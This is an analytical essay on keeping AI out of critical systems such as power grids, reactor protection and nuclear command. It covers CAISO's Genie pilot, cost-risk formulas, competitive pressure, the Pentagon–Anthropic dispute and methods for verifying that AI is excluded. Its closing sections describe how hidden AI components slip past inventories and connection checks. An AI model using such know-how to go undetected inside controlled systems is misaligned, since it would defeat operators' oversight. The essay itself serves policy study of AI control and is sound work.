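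Genie is a group of AI agents that share information:

1. Each night, one agent goes through the next day's requests. It checks the modelling and the likely effect on the electricity market, compares each request with past ones, and searches the notes for keywords. It gets through more than 500 requests in under eight minutes.
2. The agent writes a report that flags anything unusual, and reviewers read it when they start work.
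3. During the day, a second agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third watches the most critical outages and warns of new problems.
4. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

CAISO's own account is more cautious. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the reviews to airport security, because a single bad entry can be costly. They call the AI's suggestions advisory and report no measured savings. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success, but in July 2025 it was still working out how long reviews took without AI. At the end of that year, CAISO's chief executive called the project a pilot (Mainzer 2025, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). Khuhro says it is now in daily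 use.

The eight minutes are only computer time. People still review the requests afterwards, and Khuhro doesn't say how long that now takes, so we can't conclude that AI has cut 40 hours of work to eight minutes. If an analyst costs $100 an hour, 40 hours a day comes to about $1.5 million a year, so AI can't save more than that in analysts' time on this task.

Catching errors could be worth more, but nobody has published a count of the errors Genie has caught or missed. Asked how to test for missed events, Khuhro's panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people as a second check. That check works only if reviewers also look carefully at requests the AI didn't flag, which limits how much time they can save.

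Any benefits CAISO, California's main grid operator, has gained from AI came without letting AI make decisions. A complete ban on AI would give up those benefits, but a ban limited to decision-making wouldn't.

### Benefit against consequence

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has compared these costs across many uses of AI. In their September 2025 assessment, Stewart and colleagues rate how bad it would be if a utility's AI failed or an attacker corrupted it, and separately how bad it would be to go without AI:

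| Use | If the AI goes wrong | If the utility goes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which equipment needs maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on the grid | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

They also rate the loss from going without AI in outage management as moderate. On these ratings, the case for exclusion is strongest for autonomous control, where AI could do the most damage and a utility loses less by refusing it. Whether to exclude AI from fault finding is a harder choice, because the potential damage and the loss from exclusion are both rated high.

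The ratings are judgments without dollar values, and some are debatable. INL rates the cost of forgoing AI in maintenance as low, yet warns that undetected wear could lead to catastrophic failures. The paper's most concrete benefit also comes largely from maintenance. Entergy Louisiana uses AI to predict which transformers are close to failing, and the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost service. These counts are hard to check because nobody can know whether a replaced transformer would have failed.

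Some of the largest savings from AI don't require putting it in a control loop. INL reports that a chatbot at Octopus Energy, a British supplier, handles 44% of customer inquiries, equivalent to the work of 250 people. The Southwest Power Pool, an American grid operator, expects AI to shorten studies of new power stations by up to 80%, from 18–27 months to perhaps 4 or 5. These studies are planning work, which AI could do on a copy of the data.

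The efficiency a utility gives up by excluding AI is the difference between AI and the best conventional tool, which is probably smaller than the difference between AI and the utility's current tools. Transgrid, which runs the transmission network in New South Wales, expected that without better control-room tools it would probably have to restrict the power system more often (Transgrid's *System Security Roadmap Operational Technology Upgrades*). CAISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* describes some older tools that had struggled to produce accurate results quickly enough. In both cases, ordinary software might provide much of the improvement.

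### Protection that AI might have provided

Stewart and colleagues give fault detection a high rating partly for safety reasons. If a power line falls in dry country, a delay of a few minutes in detecting it can lead to a wildfire. They also describe research systems that detect attacks on automatic generation control in near real time and use a language model to explain the diagnosis to operators.

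The value of this protection depends on how likely disasters are and how many of them AI would prevent. Dragos and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan modelled worldwide losses from disrupted operational technology (OT) and estimated almost $330 billion in a year so bad that it comes once in 250 years, according to Daily Security Review's *Financial Impact From Severe OT Events Could Top $300B*. Spread over 250 years, that is about $1.3 billion a year. If AI prevented 30% of such losses, it would save about $400 million a year across all industries and countries.

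But the 30% figure is invented, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the true one. The 68% patching rate in DARPA's contest can't be used instead, since one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker.

Partial exclusion keeps much of this protection, since AI can still search code and monitor a plant. The utility mainly gives up an automatic response within seconds, a loss that is serious when a power line falls but less so when an intruder spends weeks looking around.

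### Manual skills and separate equipment

The third cost, duplicating shared services, is the easiest to see but one of the hardest to price. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) encourages operators to be able to run vital systems in isolation for three months. A utility that does this needs separate versions of many services that its control systems normally share with its offices. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists data storage, backups, login systems, security certificates and the physical computers that host virtual machines, but gives no figure for the cost.

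The closest figures come from what Australian companies expected to spend to comply with infrastructure security law. Diep (2021), in *FY24-28 Critical Infrastructure Uplift OT Environment*, compared three options for Transgrid's OT:

| Option | Capital cost |
|---|---|
| Maintain current security | A$0.22 million |
| Meet the core requirements | A$1.23 million |
| Comply fully | A$4.18 million |

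Transgrid chose full compliance, which would add about A$0.65 million a year in running costs. Transgrid's *Options Evaluation Report (OER) Cyber Security* (2021) adds A$14.71 million for its office systems. Endeavour Energy, which distributes electricity in the same state, gave a rough estimate of up to A$48 million in running costs over five years, according to iTnews' *SoCI compliance could cost Endeavour Energy $48m opex over five years*.

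These sums are modest for companies of this size, but they aren't estimates of what isolation costs. Diep's budget covers measures such as better patching, firewall checks and control over who has access. It doesn't cover a second set of switches and servers, or the staff to run a grid by hand for three months.

Some specialists doubt that companies will pay. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* reports that the industry agrees with the American isolation programme in principle but is sceptical of its economics. Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, said in a CSO Online article reposted by longform.social that isolation requires "a ton of resources on hot standby".

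Skilled staff cost money too. According to Mainzer, CAISO's training team runs at least 30 weeks of training a year for more than 100 operators, engineers and other employees, and CAISO has a simulator with 18 operator consoles. CAISO would need most of this with or without AI. A utility that gave 100 people one extra week a year to practise manual operation would use about two full-time jobs' worth of staff time.

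Running a plant by hand can cost far more than practising for it. In 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro lost its scheduling and monitoring tools to ransomware. Production at several plants slowed drastically and the company lost more than $70 million, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. The attackers didn't touch the controllers. A utility that isolates itself as a precaution could suffer some of the same disruption even without an attack.

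Much of this third cost would remain if a utility adopted AI. Stewart and colleagues want adopters to keep a manual override, conventional controls as a backup, and staff who still know how to run the grid, so a utility that follows this advice pays for both the AI and the fallback. Keeping up manual skills may even be cheaper if AI is excluded, because staff use them every day instead of only in exercises.

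### A break-even rule

A formula can combine the costs of exclusion with the risk it avoids. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a disaster without AI, $r$ the share of those disasters that AI would prevent, $q$ the yearly chance that AI causes a disaster, $L$ the loss from one disaster, and $B$ the yearly savings from AI. $B$ should include spending on manual skills and separate equipment only if an operator that adopts AI would stop paying for them.

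Without AI, the expected yearly loss is $pL$. With AI, it is $(1-r)pL + qL - B$, ignoring the tiny chance of two disasters in one year. Adoption does net harm if the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

$$q > rp + \frac{B}{L}$$

Suppose a grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, AI would prevent 30% of disasters and save $20 million a year, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. Then

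$$rp + \frac{B}{L} = 0.3 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{\$20\ \text{million}}{\$100\ \text{billion}} = 0.0003 + 0.0002 = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

The utility should keep AI out if AI has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster each year.

Now suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, as it might be in a nuclear war. The savings term shrinks to 1 in 5 million and almost disappears:

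| Case | Share of disasters AI prevents | Highest acceptable $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, $100 billion loss | 30% | 1 in 2,000 a year |
| Grid, $100 billion loss | None | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Nuclear command, $100 trillion loss | 30% | About 1 in 3,300 a year |
| Nuclear command, $100 trillion loss | None | 1 in 5 million a year |

Saving staff time is therefore almost irrelevant to whether AI belongs in nuclear command. An advocate has to show that AI would prevent disasters, for example by catching false alarms or giving a president more time. If it wouldn't, even a tiny risk of it causing one is too much. This holds for any very large estimate of the loss, so we don't need to agree on exactly how bad a nuclear war would be.

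The formula assumes that the disasters AI causes are as bad as the ones it prevents. The ones it causes may be worse, because many utilities can run the same faulty model. If they were ten times as bad, the first threshold would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000.

The formula works best when we apply it to one role at a time. Suppose CAISO considered letting Genie approve outages by itself. This could save at most an extra $1.5 million a year, which is what the analysts cost. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, that saving would justify an added risk of only about 1 in 67,000 a year, unless automatic approval also prevented disasters. Partial exclusion seems to cost little here, because Genie's advice already provides much of the benefit.

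### How much of this anyone has measured

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that $q$ is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 system-years without a failure. 200 utilities using the same AI system would need 30 years, and the vendor would presumably replace the model many times before then. For the first nuclear case in the table, all nine nuclear-armed states would need about 1,100 years.

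A decision-maker doesn't strictly need that proof. The formula compares expected losses, so a utility could use its best estimate of $q$, based on near misses and tests of each safeguard. But that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the answer.

INL's advice on gradual adoption shows how far ordinary pilot projects are from this standard. Stewart and colleagues give the example of letting AI act by itself after its recommendations have proved correct 99% of the time. At that rate, an AI that acts ten times a day would make a mistake about every ten days. That may be fine for small voltage adjustments, but a 99% record is almost no evidence about a disaster that might come once in 2,000 years.

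The other quantities aren't much better known:

| Quantity | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| $B$, yearly savings | Partly measured: processing times and reported outages avoided, but few dollar figures |
| $L$, loss from a disaster | Modelled |
| $p$, chance of disaster without AI | Modelled, with few or no real cases |
| $r$, share that AI prevents | Not measured; contests and laboratory tests cover parts of it |
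| $q$, chance that AI causes a disaster | Not measured |

Managers may give too much weight to the savings from using AI simply because savings are the best-measured quantity. Those savings matter least where the possible loss is greatest.

### Who pays

A utility's customers will probably pay for much of the inefficiency and extra equipment. When Transgrid asked for A$163.5 million to upgrade its control-room tools and related systems, the Australian Energy Regulator noted that the rules allow such projects to be funded by adjusting the company's maximum revenue. Small utilities are worse off because a separate login system or backup server costs about the same whether it serves 10,000 homes or a million.

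In the United States the isolation programme is voluntary, so shareholders or local owners may have to pay first and argue later about recovering the money. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that companies will find the guidance hard to ignore after an incident, including in lawsuits and insurance disputes, which gives them some reason to spend the money now.

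The cost of a disaster falls much more widely. A company can lose no more than everything it has, even if the damage to hospitals, businesses and neighbouring grids is far greater. Suppose the utility in the grid example is worth $5 billion. If its managers count only its own possible loss, they will accept a risk from AI of

$$0.0003 + \frac{\$20\ \text{million}}{\$5\ \text{billion}} = 0.0043$$

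or about 1 in 230 a year. That is more than eight times the risk that would make sense for society. The managers could be entirely rational and still adopt AI when they should keep it out, which is a reason for regulators to set the limit.

The same managers may also spend too little on protection. If a disaster would cost the company $5 billion, preventing 30% of disasters is worth $1.5 million a year to the company but $30 million to society. A company left to itself may therefore overvalue AI that saves money and undervalue AI that only improves security.

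Liability could correct some of this, but INL notes that if an AI-enabled device causes a failure, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is responsible. INL also expects early adopters to bear the cost of immature products. A utility that waits gives up some savings but can learn from other companies' mistakes at little expense.

In nuclear command, the government that decides whether to use AI pays for the staff and equipment, while people in other countries share the risk of an accident with no say in the decision.

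## Whether exclusion survives competition

A government or company may decide that AI would do more harm than good in a critical system and still adopt it because it fears a rival will do so first. Critics of exclusion expect this fear to lead governments and companies to break any promise to keep AI out. Whether the critics are right depends largely on how much a rival could gain by adopting AI, which varies greatly between systems.

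### A game with two rivals

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep AI out of a critical system. The numbers below show how well one of them does, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival keeps AI out | Rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| You keep AI out | 3 | 0 |
| You adopt AI | 4 | 1 |

If the rival keeps AI out, adopting it gives you 4 instead of 3. If the rival adopts it, adopting gives you 1 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Adopting is better whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both keeping AI out.

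The result depends on the 4. If adopting alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the AI is unreliable, you do better to keep AI out as long as your rival does. But you should still adopt if your rival does, since 1 is better than 0, so mutual exclusion now depends on trust. If $t$ is the chance that the rival keeps AI out, exclusion is worth $3t$ and adoption is worth $2t + (1-t)$. Exclusion is better when

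$$3t > 1 + t \;\Rightarrow\; t > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In this version of the game, called a stag hunt after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating, a country should keep AI out if it is 60% sure its rival will do the same, but adopt it if it is only 40% sure. With the original payoffs, it should adopt AI even if it is certain its rival will keep AI out.

A penalty can work even if rivals don't trust each other. Suppose a regulator fines adopters 5 points and has a better than one in five chance of catching them. The expected fine is then more than 1 point, so adoption is worth less than 3 if the rival keeps AI out and less than 0 if the rival adopts. Exclusion is better in both cases. Companies can face such a regulator, but nuclear-armed states have nobody above them to impose the fine.

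### Which game fits each system

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is probably a stag hunt or something safer. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack gains little from a computer that launches faster, and it risks a mistaken launch. Automating in return wouldn't stop a rival's computer from launching by mistake. If keeping people in charge is worth 2 instead of 0 when the rival automates, exclusion is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike has more to gain from automation.

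Warning analysis is different because good AI would help a country whatever its rival did, so exclusion is unlikely to last. It might even help the rival, which is safer if the other side doesn't mistake sunlight for a missile. If so, both countries could be better off adopting AI. The danger is that both use the time they save to react faster instead of checking more carefully.

On power grids, the competitive pressure to adopt AI depends largely on who owns the equipment. Most companies that run the wires are regional monopolies, so a utility that adopts AI takes no business from its neighbour. Wind, solar and battery farms often sell into the same market, so their situation looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. A battery owner, for example, makes money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and an owner with a faster controller can get the best prices before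 slower competitors do.

A utility's most dangerous rival may be an attacker, who will use AI whatever the utility does. In that case, only the right-hand column of the table matters, and it favours adoption. But that column leaves out responses other than AI, such as a data diode or a mechanical trip, which might be worth more than 1.

Storing model weights also resembles the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that lets AI agents work on its most sensitive machines may get research results sooner than one that doesn't, and AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies. Theft of the weights would hurt the developer too, which is a reason for restraint, but managers may never notice a theft, while they notice research delays every week.

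### AI controllers on energy sites

Exclusion already seems to be eroding where the game predicts it would. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), by chief executive Robert Lee, describes owners moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Lee reports "serious conversations, and some early deployments" of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining.

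Lee gives no numbers, so this is evidence that the change has begun but not of how far it has gone. Lee's account of the motives is more useful. Chief executives, boards and investors are pushing to adopt AI so they can cut costs and beat competitors, which creates pressure to spend less time on testing. Lee thinks owners would adopt the same products less aggressively if they were not called AI.

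If that is right, exclusion can fail even where being the only adopter brings little real advantage. Managers act on what they expect to gain, so if they overestimate a product worth 2, it can spread as though it were worth 4.

Lee also expects an AI "reset" in which some vendors fail or merge. Owners might then return to conventional controls, but only if they have kept the equipment and the skills. A company that has kept neither may have to buy another AI product, even if it regrets buying the first.

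### From conventional weapons to nuclear support

Military AI is growing fastest outside nuclear command. In June 2026, President Trump directed the American military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By December, the Pentagon was reportedly setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

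AI can spread from conventional to nuclear forces because the two share ships, sensors and staff. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) report that India's navy is adding AI to the system that manages nuclear-capable warships. They also cite an Indian officer who claimed 94% accuracy for an AI targeting system used in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Pakistan officially urges restraint on AI in nuclear weapons, but it now faces a neighbour that says AI works in battle.

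Nazir and Imtiaz overstate their case when they say that all nine nuclear-armed states are deploying AI that shortens the time for decisions. Most of their examples are conventional, such as a ship's management system, which has little to do with ordering a nuclear launch. Their evidence is consistent with AI spreading gradually through equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear purposes.

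One proposed safeguard, "default to delay", automatically slows a nuclear command system down when it receives unusual data. Competition would make this hard to keep, because a government that feared a first strike would probably see the delay as dangerous.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether an AI supplier could limit how the military used its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

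In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused, and on 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage or spy on the government.

The Pentagon worried mainly about depending on Claude, which until shortly before the dispute was the only AI model cleared for classified work. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared a guardrail or refusal might stop the software during a battle and put troops at risk. According to SecurityWeek, Michael also described a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond, when a human operator might be unable to identify the target by eye. He considered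 an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help improve them. He also said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not hindered the military's use of Claude.

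The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what they said to each other. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Amodei's answer amounted to telling the Pentagon to call and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to Claude's use in missile defence.

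The courts have also split. In August the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

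Competition between suppliers weakened Anthropic's position, because a customer refused by one of four suppliers can turn to the others. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work the day after the ban.

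The dispute is weaker evidence about cases where a system's owner keeps AI out. It concerned conventional weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Politics also played a part, since Anthropic had repeatedly clashed with the White House. And the California court found that Anthropic could neither enforce its limits technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

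### Repeal and redefinition

A government can end an exclusion openly, which gives opponents a chance to object, or keep its wording but interpret it more loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that if the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, it must tell Congress within 30 days and explain why. That requirement doesn't apply if officials only change how they interpret the directive.

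The directive gives them wide discretion. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a human in the loop. A commander can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap because there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". This lack of agreement may explain how a Pentagon spokesman could say the Pentagon had no interest in such weapons while Michael argued for autonomous missile defence.

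OpenAI's contract depends on these definitions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract as barring the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since Department policy requires human judgment rather than control, this clause alone may prohibit very little.

OpenAI says the contract locks in the standards in force when it was signed, even if the government later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it doesn't, based on the contract's wording and Supreme Court precedent. OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This restriction is a stronger barrier than the contract's wording, though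 a drone with a good data link could in principle be controlled from a distant computer.

Redefinition can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an officer must approve every target and sees 20 an hour, which leaves three minutes for each. If AI then finds ten times as many targets, the officer has 18 seconds for each. The rule is unchanged, but the officer can no longer do much checking.

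Numbers would make such a rule harder to interpret loosely. A government could set a minimum time per target, or require that one source of missile warning never pass through AI. Until 2029, Congress also receives annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which might reveal a change in practice that isn't apparent from the policy's wording.

### Exclusions that have lasted

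Every country that has clearly described its policy still reserves the decision to launch nuclear weapons for people. During the dispute with Anthropic, a senior defence official told reporters that a human remained in the loop on all decisions to use nuclear weapons and that the Pentagon was not considering a change. The administration rejected a supplier's limits on AI but kept its own limit on launch decisions.

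Law does little to explain why AI has been kept out of nuclear launch decisions, since the United States has no statute that forbids its use there. A better explanation is that automating the decision gains little. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep AI out, because a machine that can launch by itself takes away their power to decide.

US law does require an exclusion in nuclear reactors. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. Design rules from 1971 require engineers to separate this system from the ones that run the plant day to day, so that a failure in those systems can't disable it.

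Networks created a new route into nuclear plants' systems. In 2003 a worm spread from a contractor's network into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for almost five hours while the reactor was shut down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a cybersecurity rule in 2009. Under its guidance, safety systems sit behind one-way links such as data diodes, so AI on the business network couldn't send commands to the protection system.

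These rules don't ban AI outright. A vendor could propose a protection system that contained a learned model, but would have to convince the regulator that the model was reliable. In practice, the rules have kept out most of the software that other industries connect freely.

Three things probably sustained this separation:

- **Law.** An owner needs a licence to run a reactor, and competitors face the same rules, so nobody loses ground by obeying.
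- **Liability.** American reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, and each could owe more than $100 million per reactor. They therefore have a reason to care whether their competitors cut corners.
- **Little gain from cheating.** A protection system has a simple job and rarely acts. A cleverer one might avoid a few needless shutdowns, but it wouldn't make the reactor produce more power.

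Reactors have all three, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Wind and battery farms, where Lee sees AI entering the control loop, offer a rough comparison. They also sell electricity, but under lighter rules, their accidents are much less serious, and a better controller can earn them more money every day.

Even a strong law can change, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations, including those on reactor security. If the separation rule were relaxed, the small benefit and shared liability would still discourage owners from connecting AI to protection systems, but a company in financial trouble might be tempted to do it.

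### Automating a nuclear threat

A government might resist keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions precisely because automating them is dangerous. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a leader could make the threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, which would act regardless of the consequences.

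They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three British survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version President Putin kept control of the nuclear weapons, and in the other an AI system would launch them automatically.

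| Participants | Expected chance of a Russian nuclear strike | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. The second experiment used milder wording, which omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

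Members of Parliament were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, which is puzzling because they thought a nuclear strike no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates for a machine, or that they could justify retreat to voters more easily. In their August article, they write that automation made threats more credible and people more willing to back down, which simplifies the results.

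Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, which made it unusually convincing. A real leader would have to prove that the system was on and that nobody could override it, and bluffing would be cheaper and safer than automating. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation, and they conclude from the politicians' answers that the incentive to adopt it is somewhat limited.

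The incentive to automate still matters because it works differently from the prisoner's dilemma. If one country has automated its threat, the other does best to hold back, since two automated threats could leave nobody able to stop a war. This gives the advantage to whichever country commits first, so exclusion could last for decades and then end suddenly if one reckless government automates its threat.

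### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest historical case is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

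People disagree about how automatic the Soviet system was. Popular accounts often describe a doomsday machine that needed no human, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because an officer was still involved. Some former Soviet officials have said that designers also considered a fully automatic version but that military leaders rejected it. It is unclear how much of the system still works, although a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was on duty.

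Perimeter's purpose matters more for the argument about threats. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the system as fundamentally defensive, because it guaranteed retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Soviet secrecy supports this view, since a system can't intimidate an enemy that doesn't know about it. Perimeter may even have made leaders less hasty, because if they were sure of retaliation, they could wait to see whether a warning was real.

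Perimeter shows that fear of a first strike can push a state to automate most of the steps towards a launch. It also suggests that a state can keep a human in the last step under strong pressure, though an officer in a bunker, cut off from Moscow, would have had little information except what the system reported.

The idea of a Dead Hand is still discussed. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own. A collection by Lapanovich, Wachs and colleagues (2021) includes a chapter on Russian debates about AI and autonomy in nuclear forces.

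### Which exclusions are likely to erode

Exclusion is most likely to erode when one party can gain a lot quickly by adopting AI alone, nobody can punish that party, and the rule is vague enough to reinterpret. The ratings below are judgments based on these cases.

| System | Gain from adopting alone | Who can punish adoption | Clarity of the rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Small | A regulator | High | Lasts while the law does |
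| Decision to launch | Small for most countries | Nobody | Fairly high | Lasts, but could end suddenly |
| Nuclear warning and advice | Potentially large | Nobody | Low | Erodes gradually |
| Wind, solar and battery control | Moderate | Regulators, under lighter rules | Low | Already eroding |
| Access to model weights | Large | Mostly the developer itself | Varies | Erodes without a common rule |

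Whether exclusion survives competition probably depends most on how much governments would gain from using AI. Human control over nuclear launch has lasted without an enforcer because few governments want to give it up, while a vague promise to limit AI in nuclear warning has to hold even though AI offers a real benefit there. Such benefits are a problem for partial exclusion, which allows AI to advise but not decide. Each small expansion of AI's advisory role may look harmless and useful, but after enough of them the person who decides may have little left to do.

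A common rule helps most when owners would accept exclusion if their competitors did too. For example, an AI developer may be unwilling to keep agents away from its weights if this slows only its own research. If a law delayed every developer equally, none would fall behind a domestic competitor, though foreign developers could still gain.

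## Whether exclusion can be verified

A shared rule against AI in control systems reassures competitors only if someone can detect violations. A power company checking its own plant can inspect the equipment and read the logs. A regulator can see only what the law lets it demand, and much of that is the company's own records. A government checking how a rival runs its nuclear forces can see little beyond what the rival chooses to show.

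### Evidence for each role

Anyone can confirm that a cable is missing by looking at the socket. Missing advice is harder to confirm, because an officer who asked a chatbot before a meeting looks the same as one who didn't. The other roles from which a rule can bar AI fall somewhere in between:

| Role barred to AI | Evidence of compliance | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Being connected to the system | Empty sockets, router settings, test messages that fail to get through | A model may already be inside, and someone may plug the cable back in tomorrow |
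| Carrying out a decision | Equipment that does nothing until a person turns a key | AI may act further down the line, for example by routing the order |
| Deciding | Records of who approved each action, how long they took and how often they refused | The person may approve whatever the screen recommends |
| Writing or maintaining software | The developer's tools, access logs and record of changes | The finished code looks the same whoever wrote it |
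| Advising | Notes that people made before and after they saw a recommendation | Advice can arrive by phone, in conversation or inside another report |

An inspector can check whether a system makes decisions without people by running a test in which the operators do nothing. If the system still acts, it doesn't need human input. If it stops, a person has to act, but the test doesn't show how much thought they give the decision. Approval records help a little with that, since an officer who accepted 5,000 recommendations in a row, at four seconds each, probably wasn't checking them.

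A regulator that can't prove staff aren't taking advice from AI could test whether they depend on it. It could switch off the AI tools for a shift and check whether staff still do the job properly. It could also require staff to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Staff who pass both tests are much less likely to be following a machine blindly, though neither test shows that AI is absent.

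### Checks on a single plant

In their July 2026 advice on isolation, CISA and ASD’s ACSC describe most of the checks an operator can run on its own connections:

1. **Mapping.** Staff record who owns each link to the vital systems and what data it carries.
2. **Routing tables.** A router keeps a table of the networks it can reach and the path to each. Staff look for any entry that joins the control network to another one, including old entries that survive from before the separation. Routers can also report changes to a logging server, which raises an alert.
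3. **Reachability tests.** Monitoring tools regularly try to send traffic from each side to the other. If anything gets through, the isolation has failed.
4. **Isolation drills.** Staff disconnect the vital systems and see what stops working.

A reachability test could have exposed the fault at the smaller Polish heat and power plant, where any device on a private mobile network could contact any other. But these tests cover only the paths that testers thought of, and a routing table doesn't show a modem that a contractor wired straight into a controller.

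Most of these connection checks would miss a model already inside the system. The drill, in which staff cut the outside link, is the most likely to reveal AI that nobody knew about. A forecasting screen that depends on a model in a vendor's data centre would go blank, but a model stored on site would keep running, so the drill could miss it.

An operator needs an inventory of its software to find AI models on site. Some vendors supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and may name a machine learning library or a model file. A large language model is hard to overlook even without such a list, because it takes up gigabytes and needs a powerful processor. A small model in a controller may consist of a few thousand numbers that look like a calibration table, so the operator depends on the vendor to disclose it.

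Unlike a single company, a regulator can compare inventories across companies. If 40 utilities use the same relay and only three report that it contains AI, either some inventories are wrong or the vendor has told its customers different things.

### How AI gets in unnoticed

An accurate inventory can become wrong when a vendor changes its software. In March 2024, an update to Microsoft's Edge browser mistakenly installed a component of the Copilot assistant on Windows machines, including some servers. Microsoft said the component ran no code and collected no data. Administrators found it because it appeared in their lists of installed programs. A similar change inside a cloud service would be harder to spot. If a vendor replaces the statistical model behind a demand forecast with a language model, the customer may see the same screen with slightly different numbers.

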